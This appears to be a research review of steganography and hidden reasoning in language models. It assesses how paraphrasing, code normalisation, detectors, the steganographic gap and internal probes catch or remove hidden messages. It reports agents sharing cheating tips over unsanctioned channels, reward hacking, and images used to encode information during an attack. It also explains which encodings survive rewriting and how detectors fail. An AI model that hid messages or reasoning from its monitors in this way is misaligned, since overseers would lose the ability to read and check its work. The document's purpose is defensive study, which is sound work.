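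Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has made similar mistakes more than once. It also describes the risk that a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, which could then inherit some of the same habits. Those habits would be hard to trace, because the later model might never have faced the original penalty. Both cases show that the conditions in Skaf and colleagues' experiments can occur in real training without anyone choosing them, but neither is evidence that a model learned to hide a message.

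Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. In principle, this stage could also reward encoded reasoning, since "R" is just as informative as "Heads" to a reader who knows the code. The method may therefore work better on vague or incomplete reasoning than on reasoning in a consistent code.

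In 2026, OpenAI's agents found an unauthorised way to communicate during training, but the reports don't describe it as disguised. Fortune (2026) reports that in May the company's researchers set tasks that should have been impossible within the test environment, and that agents working on them left notes for each other in saved files. Its headline calls these "secret notes", but the article describes files in a shared repository, not messages hidden inside something else. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, calls the board that agents used in the July attack on Hugging Face "unsanctioned", meaning that the agents didn't have permission to use it. Fortune (2026) also reports a case in which agents turned a wiki site into a message board for tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the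 designers did not intend, as a common problem in training and evaluations. The agents' behaviour fits that description, which is a reason to expect agents to share information when doing so raises their scores. Agents also encoded information in images during the Hugging Face attack, which is better evidence of concealment than the notes.

The notes are still relevant to steganography. Agents that can already write to each other in plain text gain nothing by hiding their messages. But a developer who read every note and penalised the suspicious ones would create the kind of pressure that Skaf and colleagues studied. Closing the channel would avoid this pressure, though agents might then look for another channel.

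### Weak models or weak training

Hidden reasoning did not appear in several of these experiments, and the reason matters. If the models were too weak, stronger ones may succeed with the same method. If the training was too weak, a developer could get a different result from the same model by training it for much longer.

The coin-flip experiments mostly suggest that the model could use a code but seldom discovered one in training without help. Robert McCarthy, who ran them with help from a colleague, trained the model from three different random starting points, and it learned to solve the task while avoiding the penalty in only one run. It learned faster and more reliably when the prompt suggested a code. It also learned faster when the researchers added ready-made encoded solutions to the training data, and its speed increased with the share of these solutions, up to a tenth of each batch.

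Reinforcement learning in general can only strengthen behaviour that the model happens to try. Ding and colleagues saw an extreme case with very small neural networks that started from random weights. A sender network had to encrypt a single bit with a key so that a receiver network could read it and a third network, without the key, could not. The sender usually got stuck sending 0 every time. When the researchers fixed either the sender or the receiver to use the right method, the other learned to match it.

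A model fine-tuned on correct examples doesn't have to discover the encoding by chance. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models on maths solutions written in prose, in which a program had already encoded the right values. The table shows how many training steps each model took to encode at least 95% of the values correctly in new texts. Guessing would score 33% on the hidden-reasoning task.

| Model | Values given in the prompt | Values to be calculated |
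| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not after 10,000 (39% correct) |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not after 21,000 (52% correct) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not after 2,000 (36% correct) |

The Qwen model had stalled at 69% under reinforcement learning, but it learned to reason through the same type of formatting with worked examples and 20 times as much training as it needed for messaging. The hidden sums differed slightly between the two experiments, but the comparison suggests that the earlier failure wasn't a fixed limit of the model.

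Size doesn't explain the pattern very well. Inkling, the largest of the six models, had not learned the task when its training stopped, although it trained for far fewer steps than most of the others. gpt-oss-120B failed where smaller models succeeded. The order partly reversed on a different hidden problem, which required following a ball under five cups. gpt-oss-120B learned it in 1,900 steps, while Qwen was still at 40% after 1,400.

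Model strength seemed to matter in the packing task, where the larger Qwen model discovered how to use a hidden record and the smaller one did not. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to manage hidden reasoning in that task from a prompt alone, which also suggests that ability matters. These are only two comparisons, and the models differ in more than size.

All of the training was small by commercial standards. Each coin-flip run took six hours on two graphics processors and cost about $48. Schulz and colleagues say that larger reinforcement learning runs on leading models were beyond their budget, and ask AI companies' safety teams to try them. The researchers who trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a much stronger model, but they also point out that developers use far more computing power in production, so they don't treat their result as a justification for training against a monitor of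 the model's reasoning.

The failures are better evidence about how easily hidden reasoning arises than about whether models are capable of it. A reward evidently doesn't produce it automatically, since most attempts failed even with the scheme written in the prompt. But models of modest size quickly learned to hide messages whenever researchers rewarded it, so the difficulty of hidden reasoning shouldn't reassure a developer who is worried that one agent will pass a short message to another.

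### How far models control their reasoning

Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model, and give three possible explanations. Developers may put too little pressure on the reasoning, hiding it may be too hard to learn, or models may have too little control over what they write in their reasoning. To keep the last possibility from affecting their own experiments, they had models hide information in the final answer.

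Models may be gaining more control over their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models can each increase this control. Both are ordinary parts of building a model, so a developer could make hidden reasoning more feasible without penalising any of the model's wording.

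OpenAI also measured how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning. Some architecture changes improved this ability, and models that were better at predicting text before any further training also did better. Training puts less pressure on a model to develop a code if it can solve the task without written reasoning, but a monitor then has no reasoning to read.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Control is an especially indirect measure of steganography, because leaving a word out of its reasoning on request is much easier for a model than carrying out a calculation in disguise. Having control therefore removes only one obstacle to hidden reasoning, although lacking it would be a good reason to think hidden reasoning is unlikely.

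Tests on recent models give similar results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers control of reasoning and evasion of monitors separately, which is sensible because a model could be good at one and poor at the other. On OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Taylor and colleagues found in tests before release that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. The same decline would appear whether a model had started to encode its steps, no longer needed to write them down, or simply wrote less about what it was doing. Supplying altered reasoning, as Skaf and colleagues did with the coin, can help distinguish these cases, because only a model that uses what it has written will change its answer.

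## Whether rewriting the output removes the message

A monitor who rewrites every output can destroy a hidden message without knowing the agreed scheme, the key, or even whether there is a message. If a tool changes every comparison like the one in `is_adult` to the form `age >= 18`, the receiver sees that form whatever the sender wrote.

Rewriting the output removes the message only if the new form doesn't depend on the old one. A tool that reversed every comparison, changing `a < b` to `b > a`, would not remove the message, because a receiver who knew about the tool could reverse them all back. The tool has to use the same form every time or pick one at random. Any choice it leaves unchanged can still carry information.

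### Paraphrasing prose

Later work on paraphrasing mostly builds on Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 experiments. They fine-tuned a model to use its opening sentences for reasoning, in a task where it had to tell users what they wanted to hear. Each user gave a birth year and said whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To guess whether the user was liberal or conservative, the model had to work out which of 18 elections the user meant. When it answered directly, it agreed with the user's political views 54% of the time. When it recorded the election in its choice of opening sentence, it agreed 80% of the time, and nothing in the answer showed that it had considered the user's politics.

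A choice among 18 sentences carries about 4.2 bits, and a paraphraser that replaced the sentence would presumably remove them. For a harder test, Roger and Greenblatt built the strongest schemes they could with the help of software, assuming a model would be unlikely to do better without it. Two of the six schemes were watermarks that slightly changed the probabilities of words. The other four prompted the model to work the message into its answer. The messages were hidden in prose answers to 256 general instructions and 254 maths problems.

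GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased each answer, and a decoder tried to recover the payload from the result. GPT-4 had written the answers in most of the experiments with prompted schemes. The researchers wanted a weaker model as the paraphraser so that it would be less able to read and preserve a hidden message. They compared two sets of instructions. One told the paraphraser to change the format and wording but keep all the information. The other also showed it the question and told it to keep only what was relevant.

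In almost every case, fewer than 2 bits per answer survived, or about 3 bits per kilobyte (roughly 1,000 characters) of text. At that rate, the first model would have needed about 1.4 kilobytes to record an election it had previously recorded in one sentence. Only the schemes that damaged the answers' quality most got more than 1 bit through.

The average can be misleading, though. Roger and Greenblatt treated each payload as either fully recovered or completely lost, and converted recovery rates to bits as in the earlier example with 16 messages. For a 30-bit payload, an average of 2 bits means the whole payload is recovered about 8% of the time, or about once in 12 answers. That would be nearly useless for hidden reasoning, where the model needs its intermediate steps every time, but it could be enough for an agent that only has to pass on one password and can keep trying.

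The hidden messages that survived paraphrasing tended to look like part of the answer's content. In some answers, the paraphraser kept an invented place name or a suggested password because it could not detect that the letters were arbitrary. A separate check for suspicious answers ruled out the most obvious cases, but a less conspicuous version of the same scheme still got an average of 2 bits through.

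Paraphrasing barely affected the quality of the maths explanations. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased GPT-4's explanations, they kept nearly all of their advantage over explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote itself, so the paraphraser wasn't just solving the problems again. But on the general instructions, the paraphrased answers scored 8% lower than the originals.

### What later work changed

Roger and Greenblatt tested schemes that could not adapt to the paraphraser, but a model in training might be able to. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training creates two opposing pressures. The model loses performance if its reasoning becomes too strange for the paraphraser to understand, but it may also learn an encoding that the paraphraser leaves intact. A developer could try to counter this by training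 with one paraphraser and then using a very different one, in the hope that the encoding works only with the first. Mathew and colleagues have tested many paraphrasers, as the same paper notes.

Rewriting can also test for hidden reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) suggests requiring a model to behave and perform about the same when a paraphraser rewrites each part of its reasoning. If the model passes, it probably doesn't depend on a code in the exact wording, although even very strong paraphrasing can't completely rule out hidden reasoning. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because rewording can moderately reduce the performance of a model that hasn't been trained to handle it. Results for Anthropic's Mythos suggest that such training helps.

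*Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) reports experiments on prose in which information carried by the pattern of a model's reasoning survived ordinary paraphrase better than information carried by particular words. A paraphraser given the pattern to look for removed much of the information.

Deeper rewriting can also remove useful information. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) measured this trade-off with traits instead of messages. A student model learned maths from another model's prose answers and also picked up that model's preference for an animal, as in subliminal learning.

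| What the paraphraser rewrote | Student's preference for the animal | Student's maths accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| Only the prompts | 22% | 78% |
| The answers, a few paragraphs at a time | 11% | 73% |
| Each answer in a single pass | 5% | 53% |

Rewriting whole answers nearly eliminated the preference, but it also shortened the answers and probably overwrote some of the methods the student was supposed to learn. Rewriting a few paragraphs at a time looks like a better compromise. Rewriting might affect a hidden message differently, because a sender can deliberately repeat it, which nobody does with a trait.

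### Normalising a program

Fixed rules can do much of the rewriting of code, so we can count the bits each step removes. The table gives these counts for the 60-line Python program described earlier, which had room for 30.5 bits.

| Step | Bits removed | Bits left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reformat the file and delete comments | 0 | 30.5 |
| Sort the functions | 9.5 | 21 |
| Give the variables standard names | 16 | 5 |
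| Use one form of each equivalent construct | 5 | 0 |

Formatting removes none of the 30.5 bits only because they didn't include any hidden in spacing or comments. It would still be worth doing, since it takes little compute and erases anything hidden there.

If a tool sorts functions alphabetically and then renames them, they stay in the order of their old names, so a sender who chose those names also chose the order. The tool should rename first, or sort by something other than the names. Other programs may call a function by its name or refer to its parameters by name, so the tool can't change those names unless it also updates every program that uses them.

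The 5 bits left after sorting and renaming can identify one of 32 messages. To remove them, the tool must unify the equivalent constructs, and if it recognises only three of the five pairs, 2 bits survive. Choi and colleagues' watermarking software already includes such a normaliser. Before hiding an identifier, the software converts every variable name to one style and every construct it knows to a standard form. Running only that step on a marked program should erase the identifier.

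The program can still carry a message when the total is zero, because the sender also chose the algorithm, the wording of any error messages, the values in any test data and how to divide the work into functions. The monitor can remove most of these choices by having another model, which hasn't seen the original, write the program again from a specification.

Choi and colleagues proved that rewriting a program based only on what it does removes any watermark that was added by changing only names and syntax. A detector can then find the right 24-bit identifier only by luck, with a probability of 1 in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. The proof doesn't cover a model that reads the original code and tidies it up, because that model may keep some of the sender's choices. It also doesn't cover a message in the program's output. Fable's pictures would still carry their sentences after a complete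 rewrite of the SVG code, as long as the new code drew the same skyline.

The specification must also come from someone other than the sender. If the sender summarizes its own program and a second model works from the summary, the sender can put the payload in the summary.

### What happened to watermarks in code

The best evidence on how these steps work in practice comes from watermarks, although a hidden message with no protection against editing should be easier to destroy than a watermark.

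Light editing often fails to remove a hidden message. In medium-sized files, Choi and colleagues recovered their identifier 97.6% of the time after renaming eight variables. In the largest files, they always recovered it, even after renaming 32. Changing every construct of a single type did more damage. When they changed the most common type, the order of operands in expressions such as `a + b`, recovery fell to 30–42% in the smaller files but only to about 80% in the larger ones. The larger files have room to repeat each bit several times. A sender can repeat a message in the same way, so removing half of the choices in a long program may not remove any of the message.

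Most other tests used watermarks that favour certain tokens, as CodeIP does, but these watermarks only mark code as coming from a certain model and don't carry a longer message. In *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024) made five random edits to each of a set of Python functions written by Llama-7B. Before the edits, a detector caught 79% of samples with one watermark and 76% with another. It caught 34% and 14% after a mixture of edits, and 38% and 1% after five insertions of code that never runs.

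These figures overstate how much of a hidden message such edits would remove. Adding useless code makes the favoured tokens less common overall, but it leaves the original lines in place. A receiver who looked for `age >= 18` would still find it. Suresh and colleagues also don't report running tests on the edited programs, and one of their edits inserts a print statement, which changes what a program prints.

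In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three watermarks against four obfuscators, which are tools that make a program hard to read while keeping its behaviour. They used two models and tested both Python and JavaScript. With suitable settings, the detectors had an AUC above 0.9 before obfuscation and close to 0.5 afterwards, which is no better than guessing. Only nine of 1,280 results fell outside 0.4 to 0.6. Three of the obfuscators caused no test failures, and the fourth caused failures in 0.21% of cases.

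They also offer an explanation. If a tool makes enough random, reversible changes in sequence, such as renaming a variable or inserting a comment, the result no longer depends on which equivalent version of the program it started from. A detector that raises a false alarm on a share ε of ordinary programs will then miss a share of about 1 − ε of the watermarked ones. This assumes that the detector's scores look the same within each group of equivalent programs as they do across all programs. In tests on 1,620 programs, 96% were consistent with this assumption, about as many as we would expect if it were true. But the tests used only 30 samples per program, so they could have missed small differences.

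An obfuscator removes only the choices that its rules affect. An obfuscator that shortened names but left functions in place would reduce the example program from 30.5 bits to 14.5. A detector that counts tokens would not show the remaining 14.5 bits.

When a language model rewrites the code, a more capable model is much more likely to remove the message. Choi and colleagues asked five models to refactor 250 marked files without changing their behaviour. The identifier survived in none of the files rewritten by GPT-4.1 and in at most 1.6% of those rewritten by three other strong models. It survived in 32.8% of the files rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which often left some variables or constructs unchanged. In *SWaRL* (2026), refactoring by models with only 3 billion and 7 billion parameters lowered the AUC of two older watermarks by 11% to 17%, far less than obfuscation did.

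Some newer watermarks survive rewriting better. *SynMark* ties its message to the meaning of the code written so far instead of the neighbouring tokens, so renaming disturbs it less. *CLASP* (2025) reports high recovery even after GPT-4o rewrote the programs. Its decoder compares the rewritten program with the most likely original and looks for differences that remain. This result seems to conflict with Choi and colleagues' results, although GPT-4o may have left more of the code intact, and CLASP's decoder uses information that theirs doesn't have.

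The most demanding test comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *RoCoMark*. They trained a four-bit watermark to survive rewriting by language models, then had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models rewrite the marked functions. They counted only the functions that still passed their tests after rewriting. On average, the decoder read 75% of the bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. After rewriting by one of the models, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, it recovered all four bits from 46% of the functions, compared with 36% for SrcMarker, an older watermark without such training, and about 6% for guessing.

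If errors are evenly spread, 46% recovery means that a function still carries about 0.9 of its 4 bits, so a project with 40 such functions could carry about 36 bits. The result may somewhat overstate how well the watermark survives rewriting, because the most thorough rewrites were probably also the most likely to fail the tests and be excluded.

The whole message survived less often when the rewriting instructions were broader. With an early version of the watermark, the decoder recovered it from 57% of functions after small local changes, and from 31% when the instructions encouraged changes to names, loops and control flow together. Some information may survive because the rewriting model leaves some of the watermark's choices in place. In one example, the model changed a marked function's loop, local variables and arithmetic but kept the two parameter names that the watermark had chosen,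 although its instructions allowed it to change them.

| Test on code | Measure | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Did the programs still work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suresh and colleagues, five mixed edits | Share detected | 76–79% | 14–34% | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, obfuscation | AUC | Above 0.9 with suitable settings | About 0.5 | Yes, except 0.21% with one tool |
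| Choi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Whole identifier recovered | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Whole identifier recovered | 100% | 32.8% | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues (*RoCoMark*), MiMo-V2.5-Pro | AUC | 0.97 | 0.74 | Yes, failures excluded |

### Broken programs

A rewrite that removes the hidden message must also keep the program working. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six models simplify or speed up short Python programs. They then ran each original and its new version on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and compared the outputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the new versions behaved differently on at least one input.

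About a fifth of the new versions that behaved differently still passed all of the programs' existing tests. That was 202 of the 3,538 new versions in the analysis, or about one in 18. The models are fairly old, the best of them being GPT-4o, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But a monitor who relies on a small test suite will overlook some of the damage whichever model does the rewriting.

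Comparing the original and rewritten versions directly is safer, and *DIFUZZI* (2026) describes a tool that does this without existing tests. Researchers have used the same approach on programs that a model rewrote from a summary, which is close to rebuilding them from a specification.

Checking a rewrite of a whole project is a large job. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can move entire projects to different underlying software. The new version must pass all 130,118 checks based on the original system's behaviour, and six other agents then spend an hour each looking for differences that the checks missed. The benchmark must also guard against agents that pass the tests by keeping or copying the old code. A monitor has the same problem, because a rewriter that copied the original would pass every test and leave the payload in place.

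Fixed rules are much less likely to break anything, as the results for obfuscators show, but they make code harder to read. Readers can't tell what a variable is for from a standard name such as `v1` or `v2`, and deleting comments removes explanations that a programmer may need. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure readability in their obfuscation tests. One solution is to keep the original for human reviewers and pass only the normalised version to the receiving model, provided that the model can't access the original.

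### Trusting the model that rewrites

A language model can rewrite more than fixed rules can, but this only helps if the model is trustworthy. A copy of the sender might recognise the payload and keep it. It could also add its own message, since rewriting a program means making all the small choices again. Roger and Greenblatt therefore recommend a weaker model that can't read or preserve hidden messages.

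In 2023, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's output added only about 5% to the cost but made each answer take about 50% longer. Roger and Greenblatt warn that paraphrasing could stop working if the best models become much more capable than the best model too weak to hide messages, because the paraphraser would then lose too much of the original's quality.

Code is harder to rewrite safely because a model may need to understand the whole code base to know whether it can swap two function calls. The weaker models in Dristi and Dwyer's tests generally broke more programs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo left Choi and colleagues' identifier in place in almost a third of files. A weak rewriter may therefore damage the program and still let the message through. Roger and Greenblatt suggest adopting coding standards that leave the sender fewer optional choices and penalizing it for output that is unusually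 hard to paraphrase.

The monitor can also combine the two methods by having a model rewrite the program and then running a fixed normaliser, which will erase anything the model encoded in names, order or equivalent constructs. The rewriting model would still control deeper choices, such as the algorithm, so the monitor would have to trust it with those.

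## How well monitors detect hidden messages

A monitor that can't rewrite every output has to choose which ones to stop. It can read the output, compare how much different models gain from it, or examine the sender's internal activity if it has access to the sender's weights. Researchers have tried all three methods, almost entirely on prose. No published test appears to have used a language model to look for hidden messages in source code. The nearest results come from Blasco and colleagues' detector, which counted instructions in compiled programs, and from the monitors that checked Claude Sonnet 3.7's programs for backdoors.

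### Reading the output

The simplest monitor is a language model that reads each text and scores how suspicious it looks. Schulz and colleagues had eight models encode a series of values in prose answers and used GPT-5-mini to score the answers. Several combinations of model and encoding were both accurate and inconspicuous when the prompt supplied the values, but almost none were when the models had to calculate the values as they wrote.

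Karpov's monitor missed most of the prose texts in which three strong models had hidden digits. Before that result, in early 2026, Karpov had concluded that agents don't yet need monitoring for steganography. That conclusion may be fair for hidden reasoning, but it seems less so for hidden messages.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 carries a message, and that a monitor catches 90% of those files and wrongly flags 1% of the others. This is what would happen with a million files:

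| | Files | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a message | 100 | 90 |
| Without a message | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (about 0.9%) would be correct, so a reviewer would have to open about 112 flagged files to find one hidden message.

For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. A detector that raises no false alarms on n clean files could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3/n. Confirming a rate of 0.009% would therefore take more than 33,000 clean files, about 30 times as many as Blasco and colleagues used.

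Checking the flagged files with a second monitor would make the remaining alarms more reliable. If the second monitor were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would flag 81 of the 90 real messages and about 100 of the 9,999 clean files, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because a file with an odd but innocent style would tend to set off both monitors.

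Judging senders instead of single files also helps. If a model hid a message in each of 100 files, the monitor would flag about 90 of them, compared with about one in 100 from a model that hid nothing. But this doesn't help with a sender that hides only one message.

In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) show that detection depends heavily on the threshold. They had two models with about 7 billion parameters each write prose answers, then used software to hide payloads in 104 of them by choosing between synonyms. Their detector received the question and the answer but not the encoding, and relied mainly on the probability that two smaller models assigned to the text.

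Rewriting every answer by fixed rules stopped 103 of the 104 hidden messages. Rewriting only the answers that a detector flagged, with a threshold meant to flag about 1% of clean text, stopped just one. The detector can't have flagged more than two of the messages, the one that was stopped and possibly the one that survived when every answer was rewritten. A more sensitive threshold gave better protection but altered 35 of 104 clean answers.

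At that rate, a million files would produce more than 3,000 false alarms for every real message. No human reviewer could keep up, but the rate might be tolerable if each alarm only triggered an automatic rewrite. With code, the monitor could skip the detector and normalise every file.

The detector's models were smaller than the senders, which may partly explain why it missed so much. But replacing a word with a natural synonym hardly changes how probable a text is, so a larger model might have missed the messages too. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

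### When the monitor knows the scheme

If there is no key, a monitor that knows the agreed scheme can decode every file and flag only those that produce readable text. This can almost eliminate false alarms.

A program with 40 comparisons like the one in `is_adult` can spell out eight letters. The comparisons have about 1.1 trillion possible patterns. Even if 100,000 of those patterns spelled an English word, random patterns would spell one in only about 1 in 11 million files. We would therefore expect no false alarms in most batches of a million files.

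A monitor that has to guess the scheme loses some of this advantage. If it tries 1,000 schemes on each file, the chance of a false match rises to about 1 in 11,000. In the example with a million files, that means about 91 false alarms, roughly as many as the real messages it catches.

Trying different decoding schemes doesn't help a monitor if the sender has encrypted the hidden message, because the right scheme then produces bits that look as random as those from the wrong ones. Without the key, the monitor can only look for unusual frequencies in the output. That was enough to detect Hydan's messages, but it would fail against perfectly secure keyed sampling.

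A weak monitor may also be unable to apply an encoding rule it has been given, as Claude Haiku 4.5 usually was with the rule for Gemini's prose texts. This should be less of a problem with code, because an ordinary program can list every comparison in a file and record which way round it is written.

### Comparing what two models gain

A hidden message is normally meant to change what the receiver does. Anwar and colleagues use this to detect messages that a monitor can't find by reading. They give the same text to the receiver and to a comparison model called the Sentinel. The Sentinel should be trustworthy and about as capable as the receiver, but it doesn't know the encoding scheme. If the text helps the receiver much more than it helps the Sentinel, it probably contains something that only the receiver can use.

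The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain from the text minus the comparison model's gain. Suppose both models answer 50% of a set of questions correctly without the text. With the text, the receiver answers 90% correctly and the comparison model 60%.

Receiver's gain: 90 − 50 = 40 points

Comparison model's gain: 60 − 50 = 10 points

Steganographic gap: 40 − 10 = 30 points

Normalised gap: 30/40 = 0.75

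A normalised gap of 0 means that both models gain equally from the text, and a gap of 1 means that only the receiver gains. At 0.75, the comparison model gains a quarter as much as the receiver.

This approach doesn't require a collection of innocent texts. In principle, it also works against perfectly secure steganography, because the receiver's behaviour changes even if the text looks exactly like ordinary text. The usefulness of the hidden bits matters more than their number. For example, if one comparison in a program signalled whether a reviewing agent should approve it, that single bit could raise the agent's accuracy from 50% to 100%. A baseline model that missed the signal would stay at 50%, a gap of 50 points.

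But the monitor must be able to intercept the text, replay it to both models, and see what they do with it without risking real harm. The effect also has to appear during the test, because a receiver that stored the message and acted on it a month later would show no gap.

### What happened in the experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure mostly on models' written reasoning, where one model is both sender and receiver. In one test, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was given its own reasoning in plain text, while the comparison model was given a version with some words in a simple letter cipher. When the comparison model was the same Qwen model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were.

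Another test used the small models trained to track a coin with codewords. One model had a single codeword for each side of the coin, another had two, and a third had none.

| Receiver | Comparison model | Normalised gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two codewords per side | No codewords | 0.92 |
| One codeword per side | No codewords | 0.70 |
| Two codewords per side | One codeword per side | 0.29 |

The gap was close to zero when the receiver and the comparison model were the same. The gaps in the last two rows were very different, even though the comparison model had two unfamiliar codewords in both. If one codeword for each side is already familiar, a model can probably work out the others from context. Counting unfamiliar words therefore doesn't predict the gap, and the monitor has to measure how much the comparison model can decode.

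A third test involved programming, but the model encoded the information in its reasoning, not in the program. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on up to 6,000 examples of reasoning written in a cipher. The model had to solve a contest problem and add a backdoor that a secret input would activate. The receiver and the comparison model then read the reasoning and tried to name that input. The gap between the two grew with more training, whichever comparison model the researchers used.

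A reader could easily have noticed the ciphers in these tests, so they were closer to open ciphers than to steganography. The gap measures whether the comparison model can use the information, not whether the text looks innocent, which a monitor would need to check separately.

In a test on prose, a model summarised loan applications and then, as the receiver, predicted the decision from its own summary. It had been trained to use a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. The comparison model predicted the decision from the summaries just as accurately, at about 88%, so the receiver had no advantage. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the tone was a public code, not steganography.

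Under the definition used here, a message can be hidden even if any capable model could decode it, as long as nobody thinks to look. Fable's pictures are an example. Fable recovered 78% of the messages and Astra recovered 88%. If Fable is the receiver and Astra is the comparison model, and neither could have guessed a message without seeing the picture, the gap (receiver minus comparison) is −10 points. The test would not detect any hidden messages, even though Fable recovered most of them.

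### Choosing the comparison model and the task

A weak comparison model makes the result hard to interpret. If it can't follow the text for reasons unrelated to hidden messages, its gain will be too small, and the monitor will report a gap even when nothing is hidden. The opposite error occurred in the cipher test, where a comparison model with 3 billion parameters sometimes gained more than the larger receiver because it had done worse without the text and so had more room to improve. This produced negative gaps when few of the words were in cipher.

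When Anwar and colleagues forced the comparison model to reason for longer about the coin-flip texts, it worked out the codewords more often and the gap shrank. But in the programming test, the gaps were larger with the newer GPT-5 models than with GPT-4.1 models, perhaps because the receiver was a version of GPT-4.1, or because GPT-5's safeguards were stricter. Using several comparison models makes sense, since a gap that persists with all of them is much better evidence of a hidden code.

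The researchers also trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the encoded information readable to the comparison model. An ordinary paraphraser could reduce the gap by deleting that information, but this would make the receiver's answers worse. The trained paraphraser is useful when the goal is to read a hidden message as well as stop it. However, training it required a receiver that knew the code and a set of questions with known answers.

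Choosing the wrong task can hide the gap. The researchers inserted sentences into some reasoning texts suggesting that the model knew it was in a test, then enciphered the words but left the numbers readable. When both models used the text to solve the original problem, the gap stayed near zero because the numbers were enough to solve it. When they had to say whether the text mentioned a test, the gap rose sharply. With code, a monitor that tested only whether each model could fix a bug might likewise miss a message about whether to approve the program. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of tasks based on the specific harms the monitor is meant to catch.

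The task must also be hard enough that reading the text helps. In the loan test, the receiver gained only 11 percentage points. The comparison model gained about 11 points more, and this modest difference produced a dramatic-looking normalised gap of −1.00. Recent models may make this problem more common, because a model gains little from written reasoning when it can solve a task without it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

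According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic has checked whether reinforcement learning taught a model to encode its reasoning by paraphrasing that reasoning and then fine-tuning the original base model on either the original or the paraphrased texts. If the base model learns more from the originals, their exact wording may have carried information. This result is not conclusive, because the paraphraser may have removed a reasoning step that was stated openly. Finding no difference does not rule out encoding either, since a paraphraser can preserve an encoded message and the base model may fail to learn the code from the examples it gets.

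### Looking inside the sender

The steganographic gap is hard to measure when the receiver is an outsider, because the monitor can't test how much a text helps someone it has no access to. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies a case where an organisation runs a model on its own computers without knowing that someone has trained it to leak secrets from its prompts. The model's prose looks normal, but anyone with the key can read the secrets in the text the organisation publishes.

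Comparing a fine-tuned model's output with the original model's may not reveal a hidden message, because any fine-tuning changes how a model writes. To show how small the change could be, the researchers calculate that a model could carry 10 bits per token while its probabilities shifted by only about 0.04 bits per token. That example is much too optimistic for the sender, because it assumes that the token the sender needs is always the second most likely one. Carrying 10 bits requires 1,024 possible tokens, and only one of them can be the second most likely. The argument is more convincing for one or two bits per token.

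The researchers used probes, which are simple statistical models that predict something from a language model's internal activity. They gave the suspect model and the original model 1,000 prompts containing different four-letter secrets, and recorded each model's activity at four depths as it wrote. If a probe could recover the secret much better from the suspect model's activity than from the original's, training had probably taught the suspect model to carry the secret into its output.

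A probe designed with knowledge of the encoding generally predicted 95–100% of the hidden bits correctly from the last layer of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% for the original models. One encoding was an exception. A different probe, designed without that knowledge, learned to reconstruct a numerical representation of the secret itself. It also did better on the fine-tuned models, although the difference was less clear when training had changed all the weights of Ministral-8B.

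The researchers then made the test harder by training models whose text contained a scrambled trace of the secret that no reader could decode. The table shows how closely the probe's reconstruction matched the real secret, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranges cover two encodings.

| Model | Original | Small adapter trained | All weights trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8B | 0.34–0.35 | 0.42–0.46 | 0.49–0.52 |
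| Ministral-8B | 0.25–0.26 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.22–0.24 |

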